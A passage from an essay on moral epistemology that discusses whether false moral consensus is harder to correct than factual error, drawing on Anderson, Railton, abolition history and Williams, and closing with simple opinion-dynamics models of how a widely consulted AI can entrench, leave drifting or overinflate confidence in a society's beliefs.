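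When evidence refutes a premise, defenders of the conclusion can look for another. In 1873 Edward Clarke, a Boston physician, argued that women should not have the same college education as men because intense study damaged their reproductive health. An association of women graduates surveyed 705 women, including its own members, and reported in 1885 that college did not in itself harm women's health. Critics increasingly turned to a different complaint, that educated women married less often and had too few children. This premise was largely true, but it supported the old conclusion only for people who already held the moral belief that women owed the nation more children, which no health survey could refute.

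It is hard to find out whether somebody holds a moral view because of a factual belief or only cites the belief in its defence. In a laboratory study around 2000, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told students a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using contraception, and suffer no harm. Many students condemned the act, gave reasons that the story had ruled out, and went on condemning it when the interviewer pointed this out. They seemed to keep their conclusion after losing all their premises. But Edward Royzman and colleagues reported in 2015 that many participants did not believe the act was harmless, so they had not given up their factual premise.

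### Feelings as evidence

Morton White, Quine's colleague at Harvard, thought that moral beliefs can also be tested against experience more directly, through feeling. Sinclair (2011), in *Morton White's Moral Pragmatism*, describes White's example of a woman who has had an abortion. She believes that nobody ought to take a human life and that a fetus is a human being. These beliefs imply that she did something wrong, but she does not feel that she did. White compared her with a scientist whose litmus paper turns an unexpected colour. She can give up the moral principle, the belief about the fetus or, in theory, even the logic that connects them. She can also decide that the feeling misled her, as a scientist may decide that a reading was faulty.

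Quine replied that feelings are not reliable enough for this role. We can check a theory against a sentence such as "It's raining" because everyone present who knows the language will give the same verdict on it. People may agree on sight that certain acts are outrageous, but they call many others outrageous only because of background information that not everyone has. Sinclair thinks that Quine later weakened this reply by accepting that all observation reports depend to some degree on other beliefs. Sinclair suggests that a child can learn the moral sentence "That's bad" largely from examples, much as it learns "It's raining".

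Such agreement would not help much against a false consensus. In the society with the mines, parents teach their children to say "That's bad" when a neighbour gets hurt and to say nothing when a miner does. The children will quickly and sincerely give the same verdicts as their parents, because they have absorbed the belief that needs testing. By contrast, a child who learns the word "rain" wrongly still gets wet when it rains, and so has evidence about rain that does not depend on what they were taught.

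Elizabeth Anderson gives feelings a more promising role. She grants that no statement about what ought to be follows logically from statements about what is, but notes that scientific theories do not follow logically from evidence either. What matters is whether experience can count for or against a value, and she argues that emotional experience can. It meets three conditions that any evidence must meet:

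- It has content, because it presents something in the world as good or bad.
- It is independent of the judgment that it bears on, because it can come as a surprise.
- It answers to the facts, because people discount a feeling that rests on an error or a narrow view.

Anderson's example is Diane, who goes into politics expecting to love it. The backbiting depresses her, raising money makes her feel compromised, and her victories seem hollow. These feelings contradict what she believed and wanted, so they cannot simply reflect her earlier values. If a colleague showed her that one of the hollow victories had shifted the whole debate, she would have reason to feel differently about it. But if she is still miserable after such corrections, Anderson thinks she would be crazy to ignore her misery. Anderson sees the same process on a larger scale in Eastern Europe, where many committed communists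 lost their faith after living under communism.

Her main case study is *Separating Together* (1997), a book on divorce by the psychologist Abigail Stewart and four colleagues, who brought feminist values to their research. Judith Wallerstein, a clinical psychologist, had described divorce as a trauma that scars children for life. She had studied families in a clinical setting, where people who are coping well seldom appear. Stewart's team instead found families through court records, followed them over time, and looked for gains as well as losses. They also asked people how they felt about what had happened. Earlier research had shown that divorce made women poorer. Many women in this study agreed that their incomes had fallen but were pleased with the change in their finances because they now controlled their money. Seventy per cent of the women thought their personalities had improved.

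Anderson uses the study to argue that values may properly influence what researchers look for, as long as they do not guarantee that the researchers will find it. Researchers are dogmatic if their values drive the inquiry to a predetermined conclusion. Stewart's team disliked its finding that some children did worse when their fathers visited regularly, so it looked further. It found that this happened where the parents were still fighting and every visit brought another argument. The team then decided to examine welcome results just as hard, including the finding that divorced mothers were better adjusted if they worked full time. On closer analysis, this was true of mothers who had worked before the divorce, but those who had been at home did worse if they took a job.

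Some of the evidence concerned things people value for their own sake. One mother had believed in firm parental authority as part of a proper family. After the divorce, that authority no longer made sense to her, and she began to involve her children more in decisions. Anderson counts this as evidence against the value itself, not only against its usefulness, at least for families in that position.

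This is a good answer to the claim that nothing could count against an ultimate value. But most of the evidence in the study concerns how well people's own lives are going, which they are in a good position to judge. It bears less directly on what they owe to others. A person who believes that marriage vows bind for life could accept every figure in *Separating Together* and still think most of the couples should have stayed together. If no possible experience would change her mind, she is a dogmatist by Anderson's criterion. Yet anyone who would keep condemning slavery no matter how many contented slaves she met also seems to be a dogmatist by that criterion, and most of us think she is right.

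Anderson also says that people's emotions reflect what they care about, including other people they identify with. The mine owners do not identify with the miners, so the owners' feelings provide very little evidence about the mines. The miners' feelings are much better evidence, but if most people discount the miners' suffering, they are likely to discount the miners' testimony too. Anderson addressed this problem in later work on the abolition of slavery.

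### When people are content with what harms them

Even the people an arrangement harms sometimes do not complain about it. They may have come to want only what they can get, which philosophers and economists call having adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour.

The economist Amartya Sen cited a health survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in Indian society. Some of the women may have felt ill but thought it improper to say so, which the survey could not detect. But if many had stopped regarding weakness as ill health, their contentment was poor evidence that they were well.

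Contentment of this kind has content, so it meets Anderson's first condition, but it has trouble meeting the other two. Diane's misery was informative because it went against what she already believed. When a woman has learned since childhood that widows should expect little, her satisfaction with little comes from the same source as the norm it seems to support. Checking the facts will not always change her feeling, because she may already know exactly how much she and her brother-in-law each eat. Anderson allows that drugs or depression can make feelings unreliable. One could add adaptation to that list, but it would then be hard to tell which feelings it has affected.

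This weakens contentment as evidence much more than it weakens discontent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that upbringing leaves 90 in every 100 people content with an arrangement that harms them, while 99 in every 100 are content with a harmless one. One person's contentment is then almost as likely in either case, so it is very weak evidence about whether the arrangement is harmful. A complaint is ten times as likely if the arrangement is harmful (10 in 100 against 1 in 100). A ruling group that cited the contented 90 per cent would be relying on the least informative part of its evidence.

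A critic who assumes that every satisfied person has merely adapted to their circumstances makes her own view immune to evidence, which is what Anderson means by dogmatism. People often come to approve of changes they cannot undo, so some of the 70 per cent in the divorce research who thought their personalities had improved may have adapted to divorce, just as some wives adapt to bad marriages.

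One way to reduce the uncertainty is to compare what people say with something others can measure, such as weight or lifespan. Another is to see whether their feelings change when they learn of alternatives. Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who had no reliable supply of clean water and apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. They then began to demand better services. A sceptic could say that the programme had merely taught them new preferences, but this would be less plausible if women who had lived with clean water hardly ever wanted to go back. For many moral beliefs, though, this check isn't available because nobody in the society has lived with the alternative.

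### What "mistaken" means

Anderson says her argument does not depend on any theory of what moral claims mean. But the claim that false moral beliefs may be harder to correct than false factual ones does depend on such a theory, because philosophers disagree about what it would mean for a moral consensus to be mistaken.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, so to them the owners' belief about the miners is false in the same sense as the belief that copper improves barley. They can accept the asymmetry, but they need not. Sturgeon, a realist, thought that moral facts have effects. For example, he believed that slavery in North America was worse than earlier forms in Latin America, and that this helped to explain where organised opposition to it arose. On his view, we should expect a false moral consensus to cause trouble somewhere, though perhaps not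 for the people who hold it. Other realists think that moral facts cause nothing, so they must explain how anyone discovers a moral truth.

Constructivists hold that moral truths result from some procedure or point of view. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if any principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. The mine owners' consensus is then mistaken because the miners could reasonably reject it, even if they have never had a chance to do so. A constructivist of this kind can accept the asymmetry with the reservation that part of the error can be checked, since whether anybody consulted the miners is an ordinary matter of fact. Sharon Street's constructivism starts from each person's own values. She accepts that an imaginary Caligula who valued torture above everything, and whose values were perfectly coherent, would have reason to torture people. If the mine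 owners' values were equally coherent, the owners would not be making a mistake, so a test would have no error to detect.

Harman himself defended a form of relativism. A relativist who measures moral truth by a society's own basic standards cannot accept the asymmetry as it stands, because a consensus on those standards could not be false. The society could still misapply them, for instance by forbidding needless cruelty but failing to notice that the mines are needlessly cruel. Relativists can agree that moral beliefs are harder to dislodge than factual ones, but they would take this to show only that moral beliefs are more stable, not that moral errors are harder to correct.

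Expressivists think that a moral judgment expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. Scholars disagree about whether Quine held this kind of view. Tersman (1998), in *Quine on Ethics*, thinks he did, Feleppa (2001), in *Quine, Davidson, and the Naturalization of Metaethics*, finds signs of incompatible commitments, and Alican denies that Quine took a side. In its simplest form, expressivism makes the asymmetry trivial, since an attitude predicts nothing and no event can refute it. Simon Blackburn, a leading expressivist, wants to keep the ordinary idea of moral error. He suggests that when I worry I may be mistaken, I am worrying that I would change my attitude if I were better informed, more imaginative or more sympathetic. He can therefore call the owners mistaken while accepting that they may never find out.

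Andy Egan objected in 2007 that Blackburn's account leaves no room for one kind of error. Suppose I hold a moral attitude so firmly that no change I would count as an improvement could remove it. On Blackburn's account, I can think that other people's attitudes of this kind are mistaken, but I have no way to suspect my own. A whole society could be in the same position if its members saw anything that might lead them to give up their moral consensus as a change for the worse, and so rejected it.

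## How have societies corrected moral mistakes?

In 1760 slavery was legal in every European colony in the Americas, and many of the people who profited from it considered themselves good Christians. No country permits it today, though it continues illegally. So a moral consensus can collapse, even if its holders would once have resisted anything likely to change their minds. Philosophers and historians disagree about why the consensus on slavery collapsed, and about whether societies can count on such causes.

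### Discontent as feedback

In "Moral Realism" (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton described a process that could correct a norm even if nobody saw that it was wrong. He started with how individuals learn what is good for them. In one example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and clear liquids would help him more. If he happens to drink some and feels better, he may begin to want them without ever learning that he was dehydrated.

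Railton thought that something similar can happen to a whole society:

1. Under some norm, one group's interests count for less than other people's.
2. Members of the group become discontented, perhaps without knowing why. Morale sinks and authority weakens, even if everyone believes that the society is just.
3. The group and its allies put pressure on the rest of society, which makes the norm more costly to maintain.
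4. Norms shift toward giving the group's interests more weight.

He defined a right norm as one that people would rationally approve if they had full and vivid information and counted everyone's interests equally. By this definition, discontent is feedback about whether a norm is right. He compared this to saying that a roof collapsed because its rafters ought to have been thicker. The "ought" helps explain the collapse because snow brings down roofs whose rafters are thinner than they ought to be.

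On this account, the belief that a norm is unjust may come late. Railton noted that long-suffering groups often rebel only when somebody takes away a customary right, and that at first they simply want it back.

He allowed that unrest may not follow if a group has learned to want only what it gets, as in the cases of adaptive preferences, or if it is too scattered, weak or frightened to organise. Unrest becomes more likely when repression weakens, when the group gains resources, or when its members stop believing that change is impossible. The owners in the mining society could therefore block the process for a long time by hiring guards and keeping the miners apart.

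Railton expected the process to work best for rules against violence, theft and promise-breaking, because almost anyone can be a victim of these and can retaliate. He expected it to work badly for slavery, caste and the subordination of women, where one side is much stronger. Plantation slavery in the Americas began late in world history and lasted for centuries. So he predicted at most an uneven long-run trend, and only toward including groups that can mobilise to some degree. He also thought experience corrects people's mistakes about their own good more directly and reliably than it corrects a society's norms. He thus came close to conceding that false moral beliefs are harder to correct than false factual ones, at least for norms that the strong impose on the weak.

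People also become discontented when they lose an unfair advantage. In 1860 and 1861, slaveholders led eleven American states out of the Union because they feared losing slavery, and the war that followed was far more disruptive than any slave revolt in the country's history. Railton accepted that the process can push in several directions at once. But if a society judges its norms by how much trouble they cause, it can't distinguish a group it has wronged from one that has lost an unfair advantage.

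### Moral facts or the balance of power

In "How Moral Facts Cause Moral Progress" (2019), Andrés Luco defended a view close to Railton's, arguing that objective moral facts, understood as part of the natural world, are a plausible cause of some progressive changes. Brian Leiter had objected to such explanations in 2001. If people resisted slavery because it frustrated their interests, then the frustrated interests explain the resistance, and calling slavery unjust adds nothing to the explanation. Railton can reply, much as Sturgeon did about Midshipman Woodworth, that the injustice consists in the frustrated interests. Historical evidence cannot settle that part of the dispute, because it is about what injustice is.

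Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, attributed the spread of liberal values across cultures to self-interest, since large numbers of people gain from them, and to prosperity, which helps societies suppress violence and makes it easier to empathise with others. He was answering Michael Huemer, who took that spread as evidence that people were discovering moral truths. Cofnas argued that the norms that prevail depend largely on the balance of power among factions. He also expected norms that frustrate many people's evolved impulses to be less stable, because they provoke resistance. This last claim is very like Railton's mechanism, except that Cofnas doesn't describe it in moral terms.

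Both accounts predict that a neglected group will win concessions once it becomes powerful, so a successful revolt supports them equally. Three other kinds of evidence would be more useful:

- A group gains protection although it has no power and nobody powerful benefits. This would count against the view that norms follow power.
- A group loses power while its interests stay the same. If norms follow power, its protections should disappear too.
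- Societies that have had no contact, and in which power is distributed differently, reach the same moral conclusion. This would suggest that they were responding to something other than power.

The history of the American South is mixed evidence of the second kind. After the federal government stopped using troops to protect the freedpeople's political rights in 1877, Southern states gradually took the vote away from most black men, as the power account predicts. They did not restore the legal ownership of people, but doing so would have meant defying the Constitution and the North, so this does not show that white Southerners had changed their minds.

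Britain's abolition of the slave trade in 1807 fits the first kind better, because the trade was flourishing and its victims had no vote. A simple theory that norms serve the interests of the strong has trouble explaining this. Cofnas could still attribute the change to empathy, which he argues is a product of evolution and does not track moral truth. The historical evidence would then favor neither side.

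Even if Railton is right about the causes, discontent may push societies towards a different morality from his own. In his theory, a large enough benefit to others can outweigh one group's loss. *Normative Explanations* (2007), a blog post, reports the objection that a more egalitarian arrangement would probably be more stable, because people care most about their own share. A norm can thus survive because few people are angry enough to overthrow it, even if it is wrong.

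Which of these accounts is right affects whether moral mistakes are harder to correct than factual ones. If norms mainly follow power, the process that ended slavery could just as easily replace a true moral belief with a false one when a group that holds the false belief gains power.

### What appeals to principle achieved

The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes how Elizabeth Anderson begins a lecture on abolition with John Newton, the English slave trader who later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". Newton was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade. He looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

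Newton had access to the relevant principles. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown says that nearly every moral and spiritual system has described slavery as in some way against nature. People still found ways to justify it, such as the argument from Roman law that slaves were captives from a just war whose captors had spared their lives. In the 1770s American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters, which suggests that both sides thought somebody was to blame, but very little changed in the short term. Brown compares this with eating meat, which he thinks people know is cruel but do because everyone does it.

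If Brown is right, much of the problem was that people failed to act on moral beliefs they already held. Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, likewise suggests that Britons widely understood slavery to be wrong long before they organised against it. But someone can be uncomfortable with slavery and still hold a false moral belief about how much it matters, such as the belief that it matters less than cheap sugar.

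Anderson (2015) argues that the traditional methods of moral philosophy, including appeals to the Golden Rule, did little to overcome the biases of slavery's defenders in the United States. The rule tells people to treat others as they would want to be treated, which seems to condemn slavery. In 1822, Richard Furman, a Baptist leader in South Carolina, replied that a father may want his son to obey him, but this does not oblige him to obey his son. Furman concluded that the rule covers only wishes that respect justice and the general good. He thought slavery was part of a just order, so he could accept the rule and still dismiss a slave's wish for freedom, but only by assuming the belief in dispute.

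Opponents of slavery could reason badly too. The French philosopher Condorcet accepted universal human rights but wanted to end slavery only gradually. According to Tam's account of Anderson's argument, Condorcet imagined that people freed at once would take revenge and that the plantation economy would collapse. He also imagined that masters could teach the people they enslaved to use freedom responsibly, even though he knew that masters committed rape and murder. Anderson, who writes that "power makes people morally blind," thinks Condorcet's privilege and his distance from the colonies distorted what he could imagine.

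Arguments did have some effect. Brown says that in the mid-eighteenth century, people came to see the story about captives spared in war as a convenient fiction. Losing that factual premise made slavery harder to defend. He also gives more credit than he once did to new ideas about the value of strong feeling. But neither change freed anyone without a political movement.

### What enslaved people added

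Anderson's alternative is for the people harmed by a norm to contest it in ways the powerful cannot ignore, including demonstrations, disobedience and rebellion as well as argument. In her view, the powerful do not really listen to reasons from people with less power while they can still routinely enforce what they want.

Resistance also conveyed information. Enslaved people in the French Caribbean and the American South ran away, broke tools and defended themselves. Anderson argues that this showed authorities how badly masters were behaving. The authorities responded by granting rights, such as free Saturday afternoons and the right to file formal complaints against abuse. Black soldiers showed that people whom whites had called unfit for freedom could fight a war. Black abolitionists corrected their white allies, who tended to present slavery as a matter of cruelty and deprivation. They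 demanded legal and political rights, which pity and protection would not have provided.

Defenders of slavery often said that slaves were content. Running away despite the severe penalties was strong evidence against this. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Brown mentions masters who cut off a runaway's ear or arm, or severed a hamstring.

Tam objects that this account does not fit one of Anderson's central examples, the British campaign against the slave trade. Its founders, petitioners and sugar boycotters were mostly white Britons, so enslaved people had no equal or direct part in it. Tam thinks the campaigners succeeded by persuading Britons that the trade dishonoured the nation. Brown says that none of the abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted. The advocacy group Animal Charity Evaluators reports a historical consensus that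 the threat of uprisings was not a major factor in the abolition of the trade in 1807, and that opponents of abolition invoked the threat far more often than supporters did.

The objection is strong for 1807 but weaker for the end of slavery itself. Animal Charity Evaluators says that the 1823 rising in Demerara, now part of Guyana, eventually made British opinion more favourable to emancipation. Tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans rebelled at the end of 1831, and Parliament voted to abolish slavery less than two years later. The timing doesn't prove that the revolt caused the vote, but by then it was harder to believe that slavery could continue peacefully. However, *Anticipating Freedom*, a dissertation on Barbados, argues that resistance there also influenced Parliament's decision to delay full freedom with a transitional period.

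### What the free-labour experiments tested

Anderson's second way of correcting moral beliefs is the experiment in living, in which a group tries to live by a different norm and both the group and others can learn from the attempt. *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson, 2023) argues that we can judge whether a change is progress by looking at how it came about, without assuming that our present values are correct. If people changed a norm by reducing bias or by learning from an experiment, we have some reason to think the new norm is better.

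The people who carried out emancipation saw it as an experiment. King's Collections' *The apprenticeship system* notes that Edward Stanley, Britain's colonial secretary, told Parliament that abolition was a "mighty experiment". The government wanted freedpeople to keep producing sugar. Griffith-Hughes (2003), in *A Mighty Experiment*, describes the arrangements in Jamaica, where planters received about £6 million in compensation. From 1834 the former slaves had to serve an "apprenticeship" of four to six years, depending on their occupation, which was supposed to turn them into wage workers. Apprentices owed their former masters unpaid labour for most of the working week, and paid magistrates took over the power to punish them. The system ended early, in 1838.

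Abolitionists hoped freedpeople would become "peasants". *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation* (2020) points out that by this they meant people who would keep working on plantations, not smallholders or tenant farmers.

Many freedpeople in Jamaica wanted land instead. They left the estates or worked fewer hours on them and grew their own food, and sugar production fell steeply. White observers, including abolitionists, took this as a sign that black people were not fit for freedom. Anderson replies that freedpeople had good reasons to grow food, recover from injuries and spend time with their families. The observers praised being one's own boss as the essence of freedom, but treated freedpeople's attempts to become their own bosses as laziness.

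Everyone could agree on how much sugar Jamaica exported but not on whether a fall in exports was a failure, much as the owners and the miners would disagree about the mines. This is why Anderson (2014) cares so much about who interprets an experiment. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, she argues that systematic moral bias is more likely to be corrected when everyone affected can help design the experiment and say what it showed.

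Anderson applies this to Haiti and the United States as well as Jamaica. Haiti's leaders, beginning with Toussaint Louverture, tried to keep former slaves on the plantations because they needed export crops to pay for an army. Many workers preferred their own plots and took them when they could. In the American South, landowners and many federal officials expected freedpeople to work in supervised gangs for wages. Freedpeople resisted, and sharecropping developed partly as a compromise. Each family farmed a plot in return for part of the crop, which gave families more control over their work but left many of them in debt. Anderson concludes that in all three places, freedpeople's participation led to greater freedom than many white abolitionists would have reached through moral argument alone, but only partly corrected racist beliefs.

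The experiments tested some factual predictions directly. Condorcet had feared revenge and disorder, but no massacre followed when apprenticeship ended in the British Caribbean in August 1838. The evidence from Haiti was less clear. Its new rulers ordered the killing of most of the remaining French in 1804, and defenders of slavery cited this for decades. But the killings came after a long war in which France had tried to restore slavery by force, so they revealed little about how a peaceful emancipation would go.

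Two things limit how much such experiments can correct. In the British case, Parliament decided to abolish slavery before the experiment began, so the results could not have prompted the decision. They could only influence what freedom came to mean and what people elsewhere thought of abolition. Anderson's method also assumes that everyone affected should have a say. The mine owners would reject this, and an experiment they designed and interpreted would probably confirm their opinion.

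### Whether abolition had to happen

William MacAskill drew on Brown's research in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that abolition was not inevitable. Brown agrees, for several reasons. Slavery existed in some form in most civilisations, and he finds no movement before the eighteenth century that aimed to abolish it as such. Earlier critics attacked particular practices, as when the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish Crown's right to enslave the people it had conquered in the Americas. The Atlantic trade was also profitable, and Brown knows of no slaveholding society that simply decided it had had enough of slavery.

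Brown thinks the British antislavery movement depended on unusual circumstances. The American Revolution split the empire's political elite and made it useful for each side to accuse the other over slavery. The Quakers, a Christian group with no fixed doctrine, gave dissenters more room than other churches did, and members who opposed slaveholding made opposition to it a test of being a good Quaker. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the movement's most important figure in England, was in his early twenties and wanted to make a name for himself. After 1815 Britain was powerful enough to press other countries to give up the slave trade. Brown says no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or force.

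Together, these claims imply that a lasting movement to abolish slavery everywhere began independently only once. Brown told 80,000 Hours that the changes were "very unlikely", but in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he says they were not inevitable and declines to call them unlikely.

His claim about other countries also needs qualifying, because some places acted against slavery without following Britain. The rebels of Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, forced local officials to declare emancipation in 1793. France extended it to its other colonies the next year, though Napoleon reversed this in 1802. Vermont, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had acted against slavery earlier. But these cases are not fully independent, because they all belonged to the same Atlantic world, with its shared books, wars and churches.

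A single origin is weak evidence that a development was improbable, because the first success may prevent others. Once Britain was pressing the world to give up the slave trade, nobody could find out whether Brazil or the Ottoman Empire would have produced its own movement a century later. The long period before 1780 is stronger evidence. Enslaved people had been escaping and rebelling since antiquity, so for more than two thousand years slavery had been causing the kind of trouble Railton describes. Yet no society had concluded that slavery was wrong everywhere. This is strong evidence against the idea that discontent reliably corrects moral mistakes.

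Slavery's long survival does not show that moral errors are harder to correct than factual ones, because bloodletting also lasted for more than two thousand years. But bloodletting survived because physicians could not see the harm it did, while slaveholders could see much of the harm they were doing.

### Victims who cannot protest

Railton's process depends on a group that can mobilise, and Anderson's depends on one that can take part in the argument. In Jamaica, freedpeople changed the terms of labour largely by leaving the estates. All these forms of correction work only if the people a norm harms can resist, speak or leave, or at least have allies who can pass on what they say.

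Animals can do very little of this. A pig can struggle or scream, and researchers can learn something about what hens want by seeing how hard they will push to reach a nest. But animals cannot organise, and they cannot dispute what people conclude from their behaviour. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast interview, Anderson says she is concerned with what we owe each other and takes a broadly contractualist view of it. That approach is hard to extend to creatures who cannot take part in justifying rules to one another.

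Animals have nevertheless gained some protection. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, when slavery was still legal in its colonies. Children, too, have gained rights without mass resistance. Railton saw that his mechanism alone could not explain such cases. He suggested that people come to include others in their own interests by identifying with them, much as a person takes account of the self they will be in old age. On this account, correction depends on whom people happen to identify with. People have done more to protect dogs and horses than chickens, although they now kill tens of billions of chickens for food every year.

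Future people are in an even weaker position because they cannot show distress. If a government buries waste that will poison a valley in three hundred years, nobody alive today will suffer from it or be able to describe the suffering. The people living there then will be able to complain, but those responsible will be dead. Someone can speak for future people today, as an official commissioner for future generations does in Wales, but they cannot correct a representative who misunderstands what they need.

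In "The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe" (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argued that our society is probably committing serious, large-scale wrongs without knowing it. His inductive argument is that most other societies have committed such wrongs without recognising them, and we have little reason to think we are an exception.

His other argument is that a society could be badly wrong in many ways, such as about who counts morally, what harms them, or what it owes to strangers. Each mistake may seem unlikely, but the chance of making at least one can still be high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society faces fourteen such questions and has a 95 per cent chance of being right about each. If its answers are independent, its chance of being right about all of them is 0.95 to the power of 14, or about 49 per cent. The chance would be higher if the answers tended to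 be right or wrong together.

We know about past moral catastrophes mainly because somebody eventually corrected the beliefs behind them, and the victims' protests often helped. The moral mistakes that remain are therefore more likely to be ones whose victims cannot protest. Modern societies may be more open to criticism than earlier ones were, which is a good reason to expect fewer mistakes about people who can criticise, but a much weaker reason to expect fewer about chickens or the people of the poisoned valley.

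Williams concluded that a society should treat the search for its own moral mistakes as urgent, and that it should save resources and stay flexible so that it can change quickly when it finds one. The history of abolition gives some support for saving resources. Britain paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending, and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. A poorer state might not have been able to afford the compensation. Searching for moral mistakes is harder. When the people harmed cannot protest, the search has to rely mostly on research, argument and sympathy, and in the case of slavery these achieved little until people organised to act on them.

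## Does an untested consensus stay fixed or drift?

Suppose that the miners in the invented mining society never manage to protest, and that nobody there tries another way of running the mines. The owners' belief about whose suffering counts would go untested, but it could still change, because testing is only one of the things that can change a belief. Children copy their parents imperfectly, and a popular play can make an audience sympathise with a character they expected to despise. Either might shift the belief without showing that it is false.

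### A model of one belief

Some simple arithmetic shows when such shifts add up and when they fade. The model below is an invented illustration that nobody has fitted to data. Let b(t) be a society's average belief in round t, where a round might be a year and the scale runs from 0 to 1. For copper, 0 could mean that it does nothing for barley and 1 that it raises the yield by a third. Then:

b(t+1) = αT + βa + (1 − α − β)b(t) + noise

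T is the truth, a is the position of an AI that everyone consults, α is the weight people give to evidence and β is the weight they give to the AI. They give the remaining weight to what they already believed. Noise stands for the plays, the imperfect copying and anything else that moves opinion in no particular direction.

For a moral belief, α covers all corrective feedback, not just reality tests, so it may be small but not 0. Someone who thinks there are no moral truths would set α to 0 and ignore T.

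The truth term follows Hegselmann and Krause's *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour* (2006), which models groups whose members average their opinions with one another, while some members, the "truth seekers", are also drawn toward the truth. The AI term has a precedent in *Opinion dynamics of social learning with a conflicting source*, which studies versions of this model in which a second source competes with the truth.

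Without noise, and with α = 0.05 and β = 0, each round removes 5 per cent of the error, so the error halves in about 13.5 rounds. If a society starts out certain about copper (b = 1, when the truth is 0), its belief falls below 0.1 after 45 harvests.

Adding an AI that is wrong about copper (a = 1), with β = 0.2, makes belief settle at 0.8, where the two pulls balance. Each round, evidence moves belief down by 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 and the AI moves it up by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The evidence keeps belief below 1, but more years of it will not move belief any further. If α is 0, belief ends up at the AI's position however weak the AI's pull is. With β = 0.01, it takes 69 rounds to cover half the distance.

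Hegselmann and Krause modeled people who listen only to those whose opinions are near their own, and showed how little evidence such a group may need. If everyone has some inclination to seek the truth, however small, the group reaches a consensus on the truth under rather weak conditions. Under certain conditions, even a single truth seeker can lead everyone else there. Kurz and Rambau (2014), in *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics*, proved that all truth seekers eventually reach the truth even if other members ignore it. This can take arbitrarily long, because a truth seeker who has almost arrived may come within range of someone on the far side of the truth and move away again. The other members may never arrive, because a group that starts too far away never hears the truth seekers.

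Without truth seekers, opinions in the model still settle, though not necessarily on the truth. In an example from Kurz and Rambau, twelve people with opinions spread along a line form five clusters within three rounds, and their opinions never change again. These untested opinions stay fixed only because nothing in the model could disturb them.

### What noise does

The table shows how far belief strays in 100 rounds under different conditions if each round adds a random shift with variance s². Variance is the average squared distance from the expected value, and its square root gives a typical distance. The last column assumes s is 0.02, so opinion shifts by about a fiftieth of the scale in a typical year.

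| What acts on the belief | What the belief varies around | Variance after 100 rounds | Typical distance if s = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only (α = 0.05, β = 0) | The truth | About 10.3s² | 0.06 |
| Neither evidence nor AI (α = β = 0) | Its starting point | 100s² | 0.20 |
| A fixed AI (α = 0, β = 0.2) | The AI's position | About 2.8s² | 0.03 |
| An AI that copies opinion every round (α = 0, β = 0.2) | Its starting point | 100s² | 0.20 |
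| An AI that copies opinion every ten rounds (α = 0, β = 0.2) | Its starting point | About 27s² | 0.10 |

When neither evidence nor AI acts on a belief, every shift is permanent, so the belief drifts, and its variance after t rounds is t·s². A real scale has ends, which limit the variance, but after enough rounds the belief could be almost anywhere on the scale. An untested moral consensus would therefore be quite likely to change by chance, with no tendency to improve, even though it would be hard to correct deliberately.

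A fixed AI limits how far opinion drifts. Each round it removes a fifth of the distance between opinion and its own position, so old shifts fade and the variance levels off at s²/(1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8s². It holds opinion in place more firmly than the evidence in the first row does, but only because its pull is stronger, and it would do so whether or not its position was right.

An AI that copies current opinion has no such effect. If a equals b(t), the AI term only gives people back the average they already held, so opinion wanders again. This AI also would not slow the correction of a factual error, which would still halve in about 13.5 rounds. An AI that developers update every ten rounds has an intermediate effect. It holds people near an old average between updates, and each update resets the AI to current opinion, so opinion wanders about half as far in a century. It also delays correction.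 With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, a factual error would take about 33 rounds to halve.

So AI mediation could entrench an untested belief or leave it to drift, depending on what determines the AI's position. Real systems learn some of their views from recent human writing, and developers choose others.

### How confidence can outrun evidence

A copying AI is harmless in this model partly because the model leaves out how confident people are. The mathematical model from Qiu and colleagues includes confidence, and in that model a copying AI can do great damage.

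In the model, N agents estimate an unknown quantity, such as the yield of a field. In every round, each agent makes a new measurement with some random error. An agent's *private* belief is the average of its own measurements. Its *combined* belief also includes what other agents report. Agents report only their combined beliefs and how confident they are in them, and more confident reports have more influence.

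A "trust matrix" is a table with a row and a column for every agent, where the entry in row i and column j measures how much agent i trusts agent j. An entry of 0 means that i ignores j, 1 means that i accepts j's stated confidence in full, and 0.5 means that i halves it. Qiu and colleagues study the case where one agent is an AI and the other N − 1 are its users. The AI trusts each user to degree λ₁, and each user trusts the AI to degree λ₂. Users do not talk to one another, so all the other entries are 0.

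The trouble comes from double counting, or treating one's own earlier opinions as fresh evidence. If a farmer reports ten measurements to the AI, its pooled answer includes them. When she takes that answer as new evidence, she counts her measurements twice and becomes too confident. Her next report passes the extra confidence to the AI, which passes it on to everyone.

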